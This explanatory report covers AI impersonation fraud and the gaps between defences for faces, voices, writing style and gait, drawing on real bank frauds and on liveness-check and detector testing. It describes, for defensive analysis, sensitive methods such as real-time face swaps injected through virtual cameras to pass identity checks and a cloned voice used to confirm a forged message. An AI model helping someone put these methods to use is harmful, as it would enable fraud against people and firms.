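# Modality gaps in defences against AI impersonation

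## What does it mean to defend one modality and leave others open?

AI impersonation is the use of generated or altered media to pass as a particular real person. The impostor may want money, access to an account or an audience, and the person imitated may never find out. Impersonation used to take skill or a physical resemblance, but software can now do much of the work from a photograph, a few seconds of speech or a handful of messages. Defences include face checks at login, programs that look for signs of synthesis, signed records attached to files, and laws that let people have fakes taken down. Most of them deal with one kind of personal trace. A bank may check a customer's face closely when she opens an account in its app, then accept instructions by phone from anyone who sounds like her and knows her date of birth.

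### One request, several routes

In a hypothetical case, the bookkeeper of a small furniture maker is asked to pay a €38,000 deposit to a new timber supplier before five o'clock. The request appears to come from the firm's owner, who is travelling and knows nothing about it. If it comes by email, the impostor has to write roughly as the owner writes. On a phone call, the impostor has to imitate the owner's voice, and in a video meeting, both the voice and the face, with plausible head movement.

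A *modality* is a kind of personal trace that people or machines can recognise and others can imitate, such as a face, voice, writing style or gait (manner of walking). The term is common in biometrics, the automated recognition of people by their bodies and behaviour. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, a set of login rules from the US standards institute, lists facial features, voice patterns, gait, keystroke patterns and typing speed as biometric characteristics, but does not list choice of words.

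The email, the phone line and the meeting software are *channels*, the means of contact that carry the message. Modalities and channels do not match one to one. A voice clone (synthetic speech made to sound like a particular person) could reach the bookkeeper in a phone call, in a voice note on a messaging app, or in a video meeting with the camera off. The combination of modality and channel that an attacker picks is a *route*.

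A *modality gap* is a difference in protection that leaves one modality easier to exploit than another for the same purpose. Suppose the furniture maker buys a program that looks for swapped faces in video meetings. Impersonating someone on video becomes harder, but a fake email or phone call works as well as before and could still get the deposit paid. Attackers may then switch to email or phone, which criminologists call displacement, but showing that they do would need separate evidence.

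Weak protection for a modality leaves a gap only if an impersonator could use that modality "for the same purpose". A fraudster can't request a deposit through gait, so weak protection for gait leaves no gap in defences against this fraud. It might leave one where investigators identify a hooded person by the way they walk.

### How AI imitates each modality

Face swapping and face reenactment are two ways to fake a person's face in video. *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines face swapping as transferring one person's identity onto another person's face while leaving the pose, expression, lighting and background unchanged. Face reenactment instead takes a picture of the person being imitated and animates it with someone else's expressions and head movements.

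The first deepfakes were face swaps made with one shared encoder, which reduced any face to a compact code, and a separate decoder for each of the two people, which rebuilt a face from that code. Running the impostor's frames through the victim's decoder produced the victim's face with the impostor's expression. The system had to be retrained for each pair of people. *From Short Clips to Real-Time Streams* (Luo, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that needs only one image of the person to imitate. It replaces the face in a running video at 20 frames a second on one consumer graphics card, and the result stays stable for up to ten minutes. It saves time by redrawing only the area around the face and using a short stretch of recent frames, since the incoming video already supplies the expression and lighting.

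A face swap leaves most of the picture unchanged, so the usual measure of reconstruction error barely changes when the identity is wrong. Luo and colleagues therefore added a second measure to the training, which scores output frames with a face-recognition network. This matters for defence because the generator trains against the same kind of comparison that a login system makes.

Reenactment also needs only one portrait. *PersonaLive! Expressive Portrait Image Animation for Live Streaming* (Li, Pun and colleagues, 2025) describes software that extracts the expression and head position from each frame of a driving video and redraws the portrait to match. The software is fast enough for live use, running 7 to 22 times faster than earlier systems built on diffusion models, which produce a picture by removing noise in steps.

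Voice cloning also comes in two forms. In text-to-speech, the impostor types and the software speaks; in voice conversion, the impostor speaks and the software changes the voice. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one free text-to-speech tool needs half a minute to two minutes of speech, while a free voice-conversion tool needs 10 to 30 minutes and takes about two hours to train. Other systems skip the training. The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a freely released model that clones a voice from three seconds of speech, less than most voicemail greetings contain, and can begin to talk within about a tenth of a second. The model can work from a numerical summary of the voice, which suits live use, or from a recording with its transcript, which better keeps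 the speaker's rhythm and intonation. The ethics statement in *VoxMel TTS Technical Report* (2026), on another cloning model, lists impersonation and attempts to fool speaker verification among the possible uses.

Writing style is harder to copy than either, at least by simple means. An impostor can retrain a language model on someone's messages or, with much less effort, paste a few of them into the prompt. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tested prompting. For each of 100 authors, they gave six models three of the author's product reviews, about 700 words each, and asked for a new review of a different kind of product. A program that measures stylistic distance then judged whether one person could have written both the old reviews and the new one. Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed 32.5% of the time, largely by reusing whole sentences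 from the samples, and the other five passed between 0 and 2.5%. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025), which covers emails, news articles, forums and blogs, also found that models struggle to imitate everyday authors' styles.

These figures need careful interpretation because the models were those available in January 2026, and Gupta and Ishihara chose writers with unusually consistent styles. More importantly, the bookkeeper does not run a stylistic comparison, so an email that fails the program's test may still get the deposit paid.

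The nearest tool for imitating gait is motion transfer. *Wan-Animate-2* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the movement in a driving video to the figure in a single image, and a lighter version does so in real time. But the figure then moves like the person in the video. *BarbieGait* (2026) identifies the same difficulty in synthetic training data: when one motion sequence drives several bodies, the data lose the identity in the walk. Imitating someone's gait therefore seems to require footage of them walking, whereas imitating their face requires a photograph.

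*GaitProtector* (Duan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) did use such footage, for a privacy tool that alters a walker's silhouettes so that recognition software takes them for another person's. In a laboratory test with 120 pairs of recordings and only two target identities, the software matched the altered silhouettes to the chosen identity 56.7% of the time. The tool edits the silhouettes without changing how the person walks, so it would not help someone who passes a real camera.

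### Four jobs a defence can do

The term "deepfake protection" covers at least four different jobs: recognising an enrolled person, detecting synthetic media, recording where media came from, and giving the victim a right to have media removed.

Recognition compares a new sample with a reference that the person supplied earlier and produces a similarity score. The operator sets a threshold, and scores above it count as a match. The system has two error rates: the *false non-match rate*, which is the share of attempts by the right person that it rejects, and the *false match rate*, which is the share of attempts by other people that it accepts.

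Suppose a bank tests a voice check with 1,000 calls from genuine customers and 10,000 calls from strangers. At a strict threshold, the system turns away 40 customers and lets in one stranger, a false non-match rate of 4% and a false match rate of 0.01%. Loosening the threshold reduces the first error but increases the second, so the system might turn away only 10 customers but let in 30 strangers, for rates of 1% and 0.3%. NIST requires a false match rate of one in 10,000 or better for all demographic groups, and recommends a false non-match rate under 5%. The strict setting would meet both figures, although NIST does not allow voice comparison at all.

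NIST's limit applies to "zero-effort impostors", strangers who don't try to sound like the target, so a system can meet it without any resistance to imitation. Hong and colleagues set a voice verifier to accept 0.01% of ordinary impostors, then played it clones of 50 Mandarin speakers, made by three free tools from 20 minutes of speech per person. The verifier accepted 43.1% of the clones from one tool, 56.2% from another and 82.7% from the third. In a sense it worked as designed, because it measures resemblance and a good clone resembles its target. The test used a research verifier and far more than three seconds of speech, so the percentages may not carry over to a particular bank, but clones could do much worse than 43% and still be accepted far more often than ordinary impostors.

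Detection means deciding whether a sample is synthetic, whoever it sounds like. *Probing-Guided Layer Selection from Self-Supervised Speech Models for Generalizable Audio Deepfake Detection* (Beheshti, Rostami and Chen, 2026) accordingly trains its detector on recordings labelled only as genuine or fake. The usual measure of a detector is its *equal error rate*, the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes it misses equals the share of genuine samples it flags. Suppose a bank tests a detector on 200 clones and 200 genuine calls. A sensitive setting might miss 2 clones and flag 30 real customers, while a tolerant one might miss 30 clones and flag 2 customers. At a setting in between, the detector misses 10 clones and flags 10 customers, so its equal error rate is 5%.

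A single accuracy figure makes detectors easy to compare, but it doesn't account for how rare fakes are in practice. If 10 out of 10,000 calls are clones, a detector that correctly classifies 95% of both cloned and real calls would catch nine or ten clones and wrongly flag about 500 real customers.

A synthetic speech detector cannot replace speaker recognition, because an impostor who calls and speaks in his own voice produces no synthetic speech. It can also flag the right person, such as a customer who has lost her voice and speaks through a synthesiser. Much the same is true of a *liveness check*, which tests whether a living person is in front of the sensor and is known in standards as presentation attack detection. NIST requires one wherever a login uses facial recognition, but an impostor who shows his own face passes it and can be stopped only by comparing his face with the enrolled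 one.

Recording origin starts with the maker of the media. A *provenance record* is signed data, attached to a file, about who or what made the file and how it was changed. A *watermark* is a signal hidden in generated media so that software can later recognise it. Both help when present, but their absence proves little, since an impostor can choose a tool that adds neither. Even a truthful record of which program generated a video may not show whether the person in the video agreed to it.

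A right of removal applies only once something has been published. In the United States, the FTC (2026), the consumer-protection agency, enforces the Take It Down Act, which since 19 May 2026 has required online platforms to remove intimate photos and videos shared without consent within 48 hours of a valid request. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) reported a broader Danish proposal on 8 October. According to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026), the culture minister, Zenia Stampe, hoped that the law could take effect at the turn of the year. Mondaq's *Proposal to ban digital imitations of personal physical characteristics* summarises an earlier draft, which covered appearance, voice and movements, but only in imitations made available to the general public. A phone call to a bookkeeper is not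 public, so the owner of the furniture firm could hold every right in the draft and have no way to use it before the money left.

The table lists the four modalities against the four jobs. An entry means that a defence of that kind exists, but does not indicate how well it works.

| Modality | Recognise an enrolled person | Detect synthetic media | Record origin | Right of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
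| Face | Face match against an enrolled image | Liveness check; deepfake video detector | Provenance record or watermark on images and video | US law for intimate images; wider Danish bill |
| Voice | Speaker verification | Synthetic-speech detector | Watermark or provenance record on audio files | None in wide use; Danish bill |
| Writing style | None in wide use outside forensic work | AI-text detector | Watermark in some models' output | None in wide use |
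| Gait | Gait recognition from camera footage, in limited use | None in wide use | None for gait itself; only for the video that shows it | None in wide use; movements in the earlier Danish draft |

Even when every cell in a row is filled, the bookkeeper may have little protection. A face match helps in a video meeting only if the owner has enrolled and the meeting software runs the comparison. A provenance record is attached to a file, so a live call does not have one.

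## How have fraudsters combined text, voice and video in real cases?

In February 2026, fraudsters persuaded the chairman of Fideuram, an Italian private bank, to send about €95 million abroad. They wrote to him as one person and phoned him as another, so that the call seemed to confirm the message. In other cases, fraudsters have needed only a phone call, or have used a video meeting to persuade someone who doubted a message.

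### Fideuram: a message, a call and emails

The Milan newspaper Corriere della Sera broke the story on 25 September, seven months after the money left. By its account, Fideuram's chairman, Paolo Molesini, first received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Carlo Messina, chief executive of the bank's parent company, Intesa Sanpaolo. The sender wrote that Intesa was about to miss a deal abroad and needed Fideuram to make some urgent transfers. Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026) explains why the request seemed plausible. The impersonator claimed that technical problems kept Intesa from paying directly, and the total, close to €100 million, was normal for such operations at a bank that manages €450 billion.

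Molesini then received a phone call from someone who sounded like Paolo Nastasi, who runs the Italian practice of the law firm A&O Shearman. The caller offered to act as intermediary in the deal. Molesini knew Nastasi personally and thought he recognised the voice. The real Nastasi knew nothing about the matter, according to il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026). Emails that looked like the law firm's then listed the companies and foreign accounts to pay. Molesini told his finance director to go ahead, and the money went mainly to China and Hong Kong.

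The WhatsApp message invoked the parent company's authority and gave a reason to hurry, the call seemed to confirm the request, and the emails supplied account details that would have been awkward to dictate by phone. The fraudsters didn't need to imitate Messina's voice, because a short text in his name was enough to start with, and they didn't need to show a face. A face-swap detector would have had nothing to examine, and a synthetic-speech detector could have examined only the call, and only if it was running on the chairman's phone.

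The request to the finance director came from the real chairman, Molesini, so a check on his identity would have found nothing wrong. An identity check could have worked earlier, between Molesini and Messina. None of the published accounts mentions a *callback*, in which Molesini would have contacted Messina on a number he already had.

Fideuram's internal controls raised the alarm only after the transfers. The bank alerted other banks, and one in China blocked more than €40 million and sent it back. In May, a Milan judge froze another €13 million in Portugal. The fraudsters had turned much of the rest into cryptocurrency.

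Published accounts of the fraud give inconsistent figures. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) reports roughly €53 million recovered and €36 million missing, which leaves €6 million of the €95 million total unexplained. il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l'IA truffate tre banche* (2026) reports €59 million recovered, which would account for the difference. The €53 million may be the €13 million from Portugal plus a Chinese figure rounded down to €40 million. La Stampa's *Banche, truffa con l'Ai*, which dates the fraud to 23–25 February, puts the loss at €39.5 million. If €95 million is the right total, between €36 million and €42 million is still missing.

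Much of the story rests on unnamed sources. Il Post, il Giornale and Sky TG24's *Truffa a Fideuram, falso messaggio WhatsApp e Ia* (2026) all relay Corriere's reconstruction, so their agreement adds little. Reuters had two sources of its own, both anonymous, and Intesa and Fideuram declined to comment. There is stronger evidence for the transfers than for the cloned voice, since Milan prosecutors have traced and frozen some of the money. None of these reports mentions a recording of the call or a forensic examination of one. A human mimic could have made the call, though he would have had to fool someone who knew the lawyer. Prosecutors have one named suspect, a foreign national, but Sky TG24 reports that the name may be a false identity.

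The same prosecutors are looking into two more frauds on banks. Il Giornale reports that the fraudsters used cloned voices in these cases too. In one, a manager authorised about €24 million of payments in May, and the money passed through Spain, Singapore, Hong Kong and Bahrain before investigators recovered part of it in Barcelona. The other cost a smaller bank about €2 million, some of which turned up in Croatia. Investigators have not linked the three cases so far.

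### Frauds that relied on a voice

In 2025 Massimo Moratti, a businessman and former president of the football club Inter, sent nearly €1 million abroad at the request of someone posing as Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto. The caller said the money would free two hostages in the Middle East, but the hostages did not exist. The impostors, who posed as Crosetto or his staff, targeted several people. Milan prosecutors received three complaints, including one from the Aleotti family, shareholders in the drug company Menarini, according to L'Unione Sarda's *The scam in the name of Crosetto*.

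A minister's voice is easy to find in broadcasts, and a target who is told to keep a ransom secret has a reason not to check the story with others. A callback to the ministry would probably have exposed the fraud, but the reports do not mention one. Prosecutors later returned almost all of Moratti's money.

How far AI helped is less clear. Reuters states as fact that the fraudsters used AI to mimic the minister's voice. But il Giornale lists the Moratti case among the precedents for the Fideuram case, then treats the cloned voice as what set Fideuram apart from them. The two accounts conflict, unless il Giornale meant the quality of the clone.

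*Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) describes a fraud carried out in one long phone call to a mother in Martinez, California. In May, a man rang her from an unknown number, said that a Mexican cartel had kidnapped her daughter, and played what sounded like the daughter crying for help. The mother followed his instructions for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico from several places. He sent her to a grocery store to collect her daughter. When she found nobody there, she rang her daughter, who had been at work all day.

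The man had asked whether anyone was with the mother and had ordered her not to speak. His fraud relied on one channel, so he had to keep her from using a second, and a single call to the daughter was enough to end it. The Fideuram fraudsters, by contrast, supplied a second channel themselves.

The evidence that AI was used here is the mother's own account. Police are investigating, and she does not expect to get the money back. A few seconds of crying would not require a good voice clone, and an actor or an unrelated recording might also be convincing. Kimberly Hyun, a marketing researcher at the University of Cincinnati, told Arshad that people tend to drop their defences when a voice has a similar timbre to that of someone they know. If so, a poor imitation might be enough to fool someone who is panicking, whether or not AI produced it.

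A resident of Osceola County, Florida, received a voicemail in a scam about a fake arrest warrant. Cole (2026), in *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff’s Voice*, reports that the voicemail imitated Steve Moser of the county sheriff's office and that the scammers also used his picture. Cole calls Moser the sheriff but also quotes Chris Blackmon under that title, and the linked local television report refers to a sheriff's captain. Blackmon said the scammers had cloned Moser's voice. The article includes no loss figure or technical evidence.

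The fraudsters in Osceola County used an ordinary photograph of a face and did not need to animate it, so a deepfake detector would have had no synthetic face to find. Cole also mentions similar scams in Georgia and Pennsylvania, where some callers had voices and tones like those of local officers, but the reports from those states do not mention cloning. Victims can seldom tell a cloned voice from a caller with a similar accent, so AI cases are hard to count even when people report the fraud.

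Fraudsters have also used voice and text together to get into accounts. In May 2025, the FBI warned that, since April, impostors had been posing as senior US officials in text messages and AI-generated voice messages. Many of the recipients were current or former officials. After building some rapport, the impostors would suggest moving to another messaging platform and send a link that could give them access to the recipient's account.

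An impostor who takes control of an official's account can use it to deceive that official's contacts. They already trust the address, so he may not need to imitate a voice or face. The FBI stated that the voice messages were AI-generated but did not publish recordings, a count of victims or a total loss. It also did not say whether the same person usually received both a text and a voice message, or in which order.

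### A video meeting that removed a doubt

The best-known case involving video is from 2024. A finance worker in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a confidential transaction and suspected phishing. He then joined a video meeting in which the chief financial officer appeared to confirm the request. According to Arshad, he put his doubts aside because the other participants looked and sounded like colleagues he recognised. They were all fakes, and he paid out HK$200 million (about $25.6 million).

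The worker had judged the message correctly, but he changed his mind after the meeting. There he saw and heard what appeared to be the finance chief, along with other familiar people who behaved as if nothing was wrong. The fraud would probably have failed if he had called any of them on a known number before paying. The evidence of AI use is stronger here than in the other cases because Hong Kong police described the meeting as a deepfake and Arup later confirmed that the fraudsters had used fake voices and images.

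In the Arup case, the worker had doubts before the meeting, but neither Il Post nor Arshad reports that the worker told the sender about them. Their accounts therefore don't establish that the fraudsters switched to a meeting because they had met resistance. Preparing several fake colleagues also takes time, so the fraudsters may well have planned the meeting from the start.

### A question that ended a call

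Failed attempts rarely become public, but one at Ferrari did. In July 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that an executive there had received WhatsApp messages about a confidential acquisition, apparently from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. A phone call followed, in a voice that convincingly imitated Vigna's southern Italian accent.

The executive grew suspicious and asked for the title of a book that Vigna had recommended a few days earlier. The call ended, and Ferrari lost nothing. An impostor could copy Vigna's voice from interviews, but the recommendation was private. The question would have worked just as well over text or video.

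The Ferrari fraud began much like the one at Fideuram, with a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from the boss, a secret deal and a call. Molesini knew Nastasi and could presumably have asked a similar question. But a target has to feel some doubt before asking, and the Fideuram fraudsters may have reduced that doubt by having a different person make the call. When the supposed boss both writes and calls from an unfamiliar number, no second person appears to back up his claims.

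The table compares the seven cases. "None reported" means that the published accounts do not mention one, though there may have been one.

| Case | Channels, in order | What the later channel added | Check that failed to happen or worked | Loss and recovery | Evidence of AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fideuram, 2026 | WhatsApp message, phone call, emails | A lawyer's apparent confirmation; account details | No callback reported; internal controls caught the transfers afterwards | About €95m sent; €53m to €59m recovered or frozen | Corriere's reconstruction; unnamed sources |
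| Moratti, 2025 | Phone | None reported | No callback reported | Nearly €1m; almost all recovered | Reuters states it; il Giornale suggests otherwise |
| Fake kidnapping, 2026 | One long phone call | No second channel | A call to the daughter worked, after payment | $5,400; victim expects no recovery | Victim's account |
| Osceola County, 2026 | Voicemail, with a photograph | The photograph put a face to the voice | None reported | None reported | Sheriff's statement |
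| US officials, 2025 | Text and voice messages, then a link to another platform | A way into the target's account | No general check reported | No total published | FBI statement |
| Arup, 2024 | Message, video meeting | Faces and voices of known colleagues | No callback reported before payment | HK$200m; no recovery reported | Police and company statements |
| Ferrari, 2024 | WhatsApp messages, phone call | A familiar voice and accent | A personal question worked | No loss | Unnamed sources |

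### Three patterns

Some of these fraudsters used a *single unprotected route*. The fake kidnapping is the clearest example. The Moratti fraud seems to be another, as does the Osceola voicemail if the photograph was not essential to the deception. Protecting the phone line against cloned voices might stop such a fraud, or the supposed kidnapper might text a generated picture of the daughter instead.

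The Arup case is an example of a *switch after suspicion*, in which the target doubts the first approach and a second approach by another route removes the doubt. Good protection for one modality can be wasted if people trust another modality more. The Arup worker already distrusted the message, so training staff to distrust odd messages would have achieved little unless it also covered video meetings.

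The Fideuram case is an example of *one fake confirming another*, because a second imitation supported the first before anyone is known to have doubted it. The Ferrari attempt followed the same pattern, although both fakes imitated one man. The Arup meeting also partly fits, since the fake colleagues backed up the fake finance chief. The campaign against US officials is hard to classify without knowing which messages each target received.

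A second fake is persuasive because it seems to confirm the first independently, even though the same fraudster can arrange both. Suppose a chairman believes that one in 20 urgent messages from his boss is fake, and one in 20 calls from his lawyer. If the two kinds of fake occurred independently, the message and the call would both be fake only once in 400 times, and he could reasonably feel reassured by the call. But if a fraudster who forges the message always fakes the call too, the chance that both are fake is one in 20, the same as for the message alone, so the call is no evidence that the message is real.

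Because the fakes depend on each other, detecting one can also help the defender expose the rest. If Molesini had learned that the lawyer's voice was synthetic, he would surely have doubted the WhatsApp message as well, even with no tool for checking text. A defence that covers only voice can therefore protect against a fraud that begins in writing, if the fraud depends on the call. The fraudster could respond by dropping the call and relying on more convincing emails, or by having a human accomplice play a lawyer whom the chairman has never met.

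None of the seven accounts mentions a fraudster switching modality because a technical defence, such as a detector or login check, blocked a first attempt. The obstacle at Arup was an employee's doubt, and at Ferrari it was a question put to the fraudster. The cases show that fraudsters can combine routes, which makes displacement plausible, but they do not show that it happened.

Publicised cases also cannot show how common each pattern is. Newspapers prefer large sums and well-known names, while companies have reasons to keep quiet. The public learned of the Fideuram fraud only after seven months, and il Giornale reported the two other bank inquiries a day later. A family that loses a few thousand dollars to a single call may never speak to a reporter, and Arshad notes that victims do not always realise that AI was involved. Frauds that use only one channel could outnumber elaborate ones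 many times over without news coverage reflecting it. National loss totals, such as the FBI's, cover more victims but do not usually record the order in which a fraudster used each channel.

Fraudsters were also using a second impostor to back up the first before voice cloning became cheap. Il Giornale lists the €18 million lost by the Italian engineering group Maire Tecnimont among the precedents for the Fideuram case. In January 2019 The Economic Times of India reported how fraudsters had obtained that money from the group's Indian subsidiary. They sent emails in the chief executive's name about a secret acquisition in China, then held conference calls in which people played the chief executive and a Swiss lawyer. The plan was similar to the one at Fideuram, apart from the cloning. Cloning gives fraudsters more choice over who confirms the story, because they can now imitate someone whose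 voice the target knows well.

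## Which protections cover the face and stop there?

The fraudsters who took about €95 million from Fideuram never showed a face, but most mature defences against impersonation protect faces. Banks check faces when customers open accounts, government laboratories test those checks, and YouTube searches new videos for the faces of people who have signed up. Voices have less protection of this kind, and writing style and gait have almost none.

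### How a remote face check works

Someone who opens a bank account online usually photographs an identity document and then takes a selfie. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts of such a system. One checks whether the document is authentic, another compares the selfie with the document's photograph, and the third is the liveness check. A passive liveness check only analyses the picture, while an active one asks the user to do something, such as blink or turn their head.

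*Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images* (2025) explains that the system accepts a person only if the comparison finds the same face and the liveness check finds a live one. A printed photograph of the customer may pass the comparison, but the liveness check should reject it. A live face swap can pass both checks. An impostor who has the victim's identity document can use its photograph to generate the victim's face in real time. The generated face resembles the photograph and blinks when the impostor blinks.

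The impostor still has to get the fake into the system. In a presentation attack, he holds something up to the camera, such as a photograph, a screen or a mask. In an *injection attack*, he feeds fake media into the system's data stream in place of the camera's footage. *Virtual camera detection* (2025) describes two versions that use a virtual camera, a program that imitates a physical one. The program may play images or video of the victim prepared earlier, or pass on live footage of the impostor with his face swapped. Either way, the bank's system receives a picture without the paper edges or screen reflections that could reveal a presentation attack.

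Some defences therefore examine where the video came from as well as what it shows. *Virtual camera detection* proposes a way to recognise when a virtual camera is in use, but this would not help against an impostor who tampered with the device by other means. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) uses the phone's motion sensors, because people move a phone in characteristic ways when they take a selfie. The researchers collected 375 recordings from 30 people using a commercial identity check. Their simulated attacks included a stationary phone and time-shifted sensor data, but they did not run a full injection test.

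### What the tests measured

In 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security ran a series of tests called the Remote Identity Validation Rally. One round tested systems that compare selfies with identity documents. According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*, 10 of the 16 systems met all the minimum requirements, and five of those also met a stricter set of goals.

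Liveness checks did worse. That round tested them against presentation attacks, in which testers tried to fool the camera and did not inject video, as Biometric Update's *Remote Identity Validation Rally enters biometric PAD phase* reported when the round opened. Three of the six active systems kept the share of missed attacks within the limit, but only one of the 12 passive systems did, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*.

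The successful passive system, made by Paravision, missed 1.7% of attacks, rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users and took 2.3 seconds. An active system from Idemia missed 3.3%, rejected 4.8% and took 23 seconds. Another active system missed no attacks but rejected 6% of genuine users, one percentage point over the limit.

If impostors made 1,000 attempts of the kinds tested, about 17 would get past Paravision's liveness check, and the face comparison might stop some of those. These figures don't show how many injected face swaps would get through. Tests that include deepfakes may not show this either. The FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2025), an industry group's certification rules, add deepfake video to the presentation attacks that laboratories must try. But when a tester plays a deepfake on a screen in front of a phone, the system can stop it by detecting the screen, without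 detecting that the face is synthetic.

*Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) reports 108 live sessions, some genuine and some attacks, with six participants and 24 impersonated identities. The attackers used two real-time face-swap tools and injected the result through a virtual camera. The defence combined passive detectors with randomly chosen gestures, and attackers took longer than genuine users to perform the gestures in a way it accepted. A randomly chosen attack was slower than a randomly chosen genuine session about 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

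Timing might help as one signal among several, but it is too weak to be the only basis for approving an account. Part of the delay came from the face-swap software and the virtual camera, so faster tools would probably shorten it. Six participants are also too few to show how well the method would work for people with slow phones or stiff necks.

A liveness check can also fail by rejecting real customers. Howard and colleagues measured this for nine commercial passive systems, using images of 634 volunteers taken in September 2024. They did not test any attacks. In office lighting, with staff guiding the volunteers, seven of the nine systems rejected fewer than 3% of genuine users on all three phones tested. When the volunteers used an automatic selfie app on their own, four systems did so, and in low light only one did. One system rejected almost nobody in office light but 66% of users in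 low light on an iPhone 14.

Using a statistical model, the researchers estimate that a typical system rejects 1.4% of genuine customers in office light, 2.8% with the automatic app and 5.4% in low light. The bank has to give these customers another way in, and an impostor can ask for it too. If the alternative is a phone call to an agent, a strict face check may lead to an easier voice check.

Rules on injection are newer than rules on masks and photographs. According to *Selfie-Capture Dynamics*, the European standard ETSI TS 119 461 requires independent testing of defences against injection, using the CEN/TS 18099 method. The standard covers identity checks for trust services, such as those that issue electronic signatures, but not a company's video meetings.

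### NIST's rules for each modality

NIST's current login rules, SP 800-63B-4 (2025), require a liveness check for faces, recommend one for irises and fingerprints, and bar voice comparison. They set no liveness rule specifically for gait.

A gait login would still have to meet the same limit on false matches as any other biometric. NIST also recommends that tests show a system accepting fewer than 7% of impostors who present a fake, but this isn't a requirement, so an agency could apparently use gait without a liveness check and break no mandatory rule. The gap is narrow because NIST allows a biometric only together with a physical authenticator, such as a security key, so an impostor who could imitate someone's walk perfectly would also need that person's key.

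NIST's rules for faces are stricter about masks and photographs than about injected video. Whoever runs the login must have a liveness check, but only *should* determine whether the camera and its device can be trusted. NIST says this would help to catch, for example, sensor emulators and compromised devices.

The ban on voice comparison works without detecting clones, because even a perfect voice clone can't get through a login that doesn't accept voices. The ban is easier to live with because NIST also requires a non-biometric alternative for every user, so nobody depends on their voice to get in. NIST also forbids two other weak login methods: security questions, such as the name of a first pet, and codes sent by email.

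NIST writes these rules for the online services of US federal agencies. Private companies can adopt the rules, but a bank may still let customers identify themselves by voice on the phone. The ban also covers only logins, not one person asking another for money. It therefore doesn't apply to the bookkeeper at the furniture maker, who compares voices by ear when she recognises her boss.

### YouTube's search for faces

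On online platforms, an impersonator may publish a fake without contacting the person it shows, who then has to find it. YouTube's likeness detection searches for such videos on behalf of people who enrol. YouTube trialled the tool with a few creators in 2025 and opened it to adult creators in general in May 2026, although not in every country.

To enrol, a person submits a government identity document and a short video of their face, and YouTube may take up to five days to verify them. YouTube then builds a template, a mathematical description of the face, from that video and images in the person's uploads. The software scans each new upload once for enrolled faces. It does not go back over older videos, according to *Likeness detection* (Rijo, 2026).

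The person can review a list of possible matches and ask for removal on privacy grounds, make a copyright request if the video reuses their own footage, or archive the match, which leaves the video online. YouTube decides on the removal request. In *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists*, YouTube stresses that it protects parody and satire, even of world leaders.

The software is better at recognising a person than at telling whether the picture is fake. YouTube warns that the list may include genuine clips, which the person has to sort out. The software also cannot look for anyone who has not enrolled, which includes everyone under 18.

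A match can now have quicker consequences. PPC Land's *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos* (2026) describes claims that can block a video from being viewed. The uploader can dispute a claim on the grounds that the person consented, that the video is parody, satire or in the public interest, that nobody altered it with AI, or that the person does not appear in it. Having labelled the video as AI-generated is not a valid ground for dispute.

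It is hard to tell how much the tool has reduced impersonation. eWEEK's *YouTube Expands AI Likeness Detection to Celebrities* (April 2026) reported that YouTube called the number of removals "very small". Few people may have enrolled by then, most of the matches may have been harmless, or YouTube may have refused many requests. Telling these explanations apart would require figures for matches, requests and refusals.

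In April, YouTube said on its help page that the software matched only faces and promised to extend it to audio in 2026. It partly kept that promise on 4 December, when it announced in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* (Diab, 2026) that it was starting to roll out a tool that finds AI imitations of an artist's singing voice. The tool is for artists and their representatives, who can request a song's removal or leave it up. They cannot yet earn money from the songs it finds, according to *YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music* (Flynn, 2026).

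Protection for speech is further behind. YouTube announced in September that it would add speaking voices to likeness detection. Stout (2026), in *Made on YouTube 2026*, reported in October that the feature was due later in the year, and YouTube does not appear to have announced a launch since. Its purpose also seems limited, as both Stout and Macdonald (2026), in *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections*, describe the voice check as a way to make matches more accurate. If the software uses the voice only to confirm a face match, it will not find a cloned voice in a video that doesn't show the person's face.

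Someone whose speaking voice has been cloned can still ask YouTube to consider removing the video, but they have to come across it themselves. A well-known politician's supporters may report it within hours, while a teacher might never hear of it.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced a narrower face-matching tool in October 2024. When Meta's systems suspected that an advertisement showing a public figure was a scam, software compared the face with that person's profile pictures. If they matched and Meta concluded that the advertisement was a scam, the company blocked it. Unlike on YouTube, the public figure did not have to review each match, but the tool checked only suspicious advertisements. It also needed a face, so it could not have matched a cloned celebrity voice played over a picture of a product.

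### Which modalities the laws cover

The US Take It Down Act mainly covers pictures. It criminalizes publishing an intimate "visual depiction" of an identifiable person without consent, whether the image is genuine or a realistic fake. Its 48-hour removal duty covers the same kind of material. The law does not cover an audio-only sexual recording in someone's cloned voice or an explicit story written in their style.

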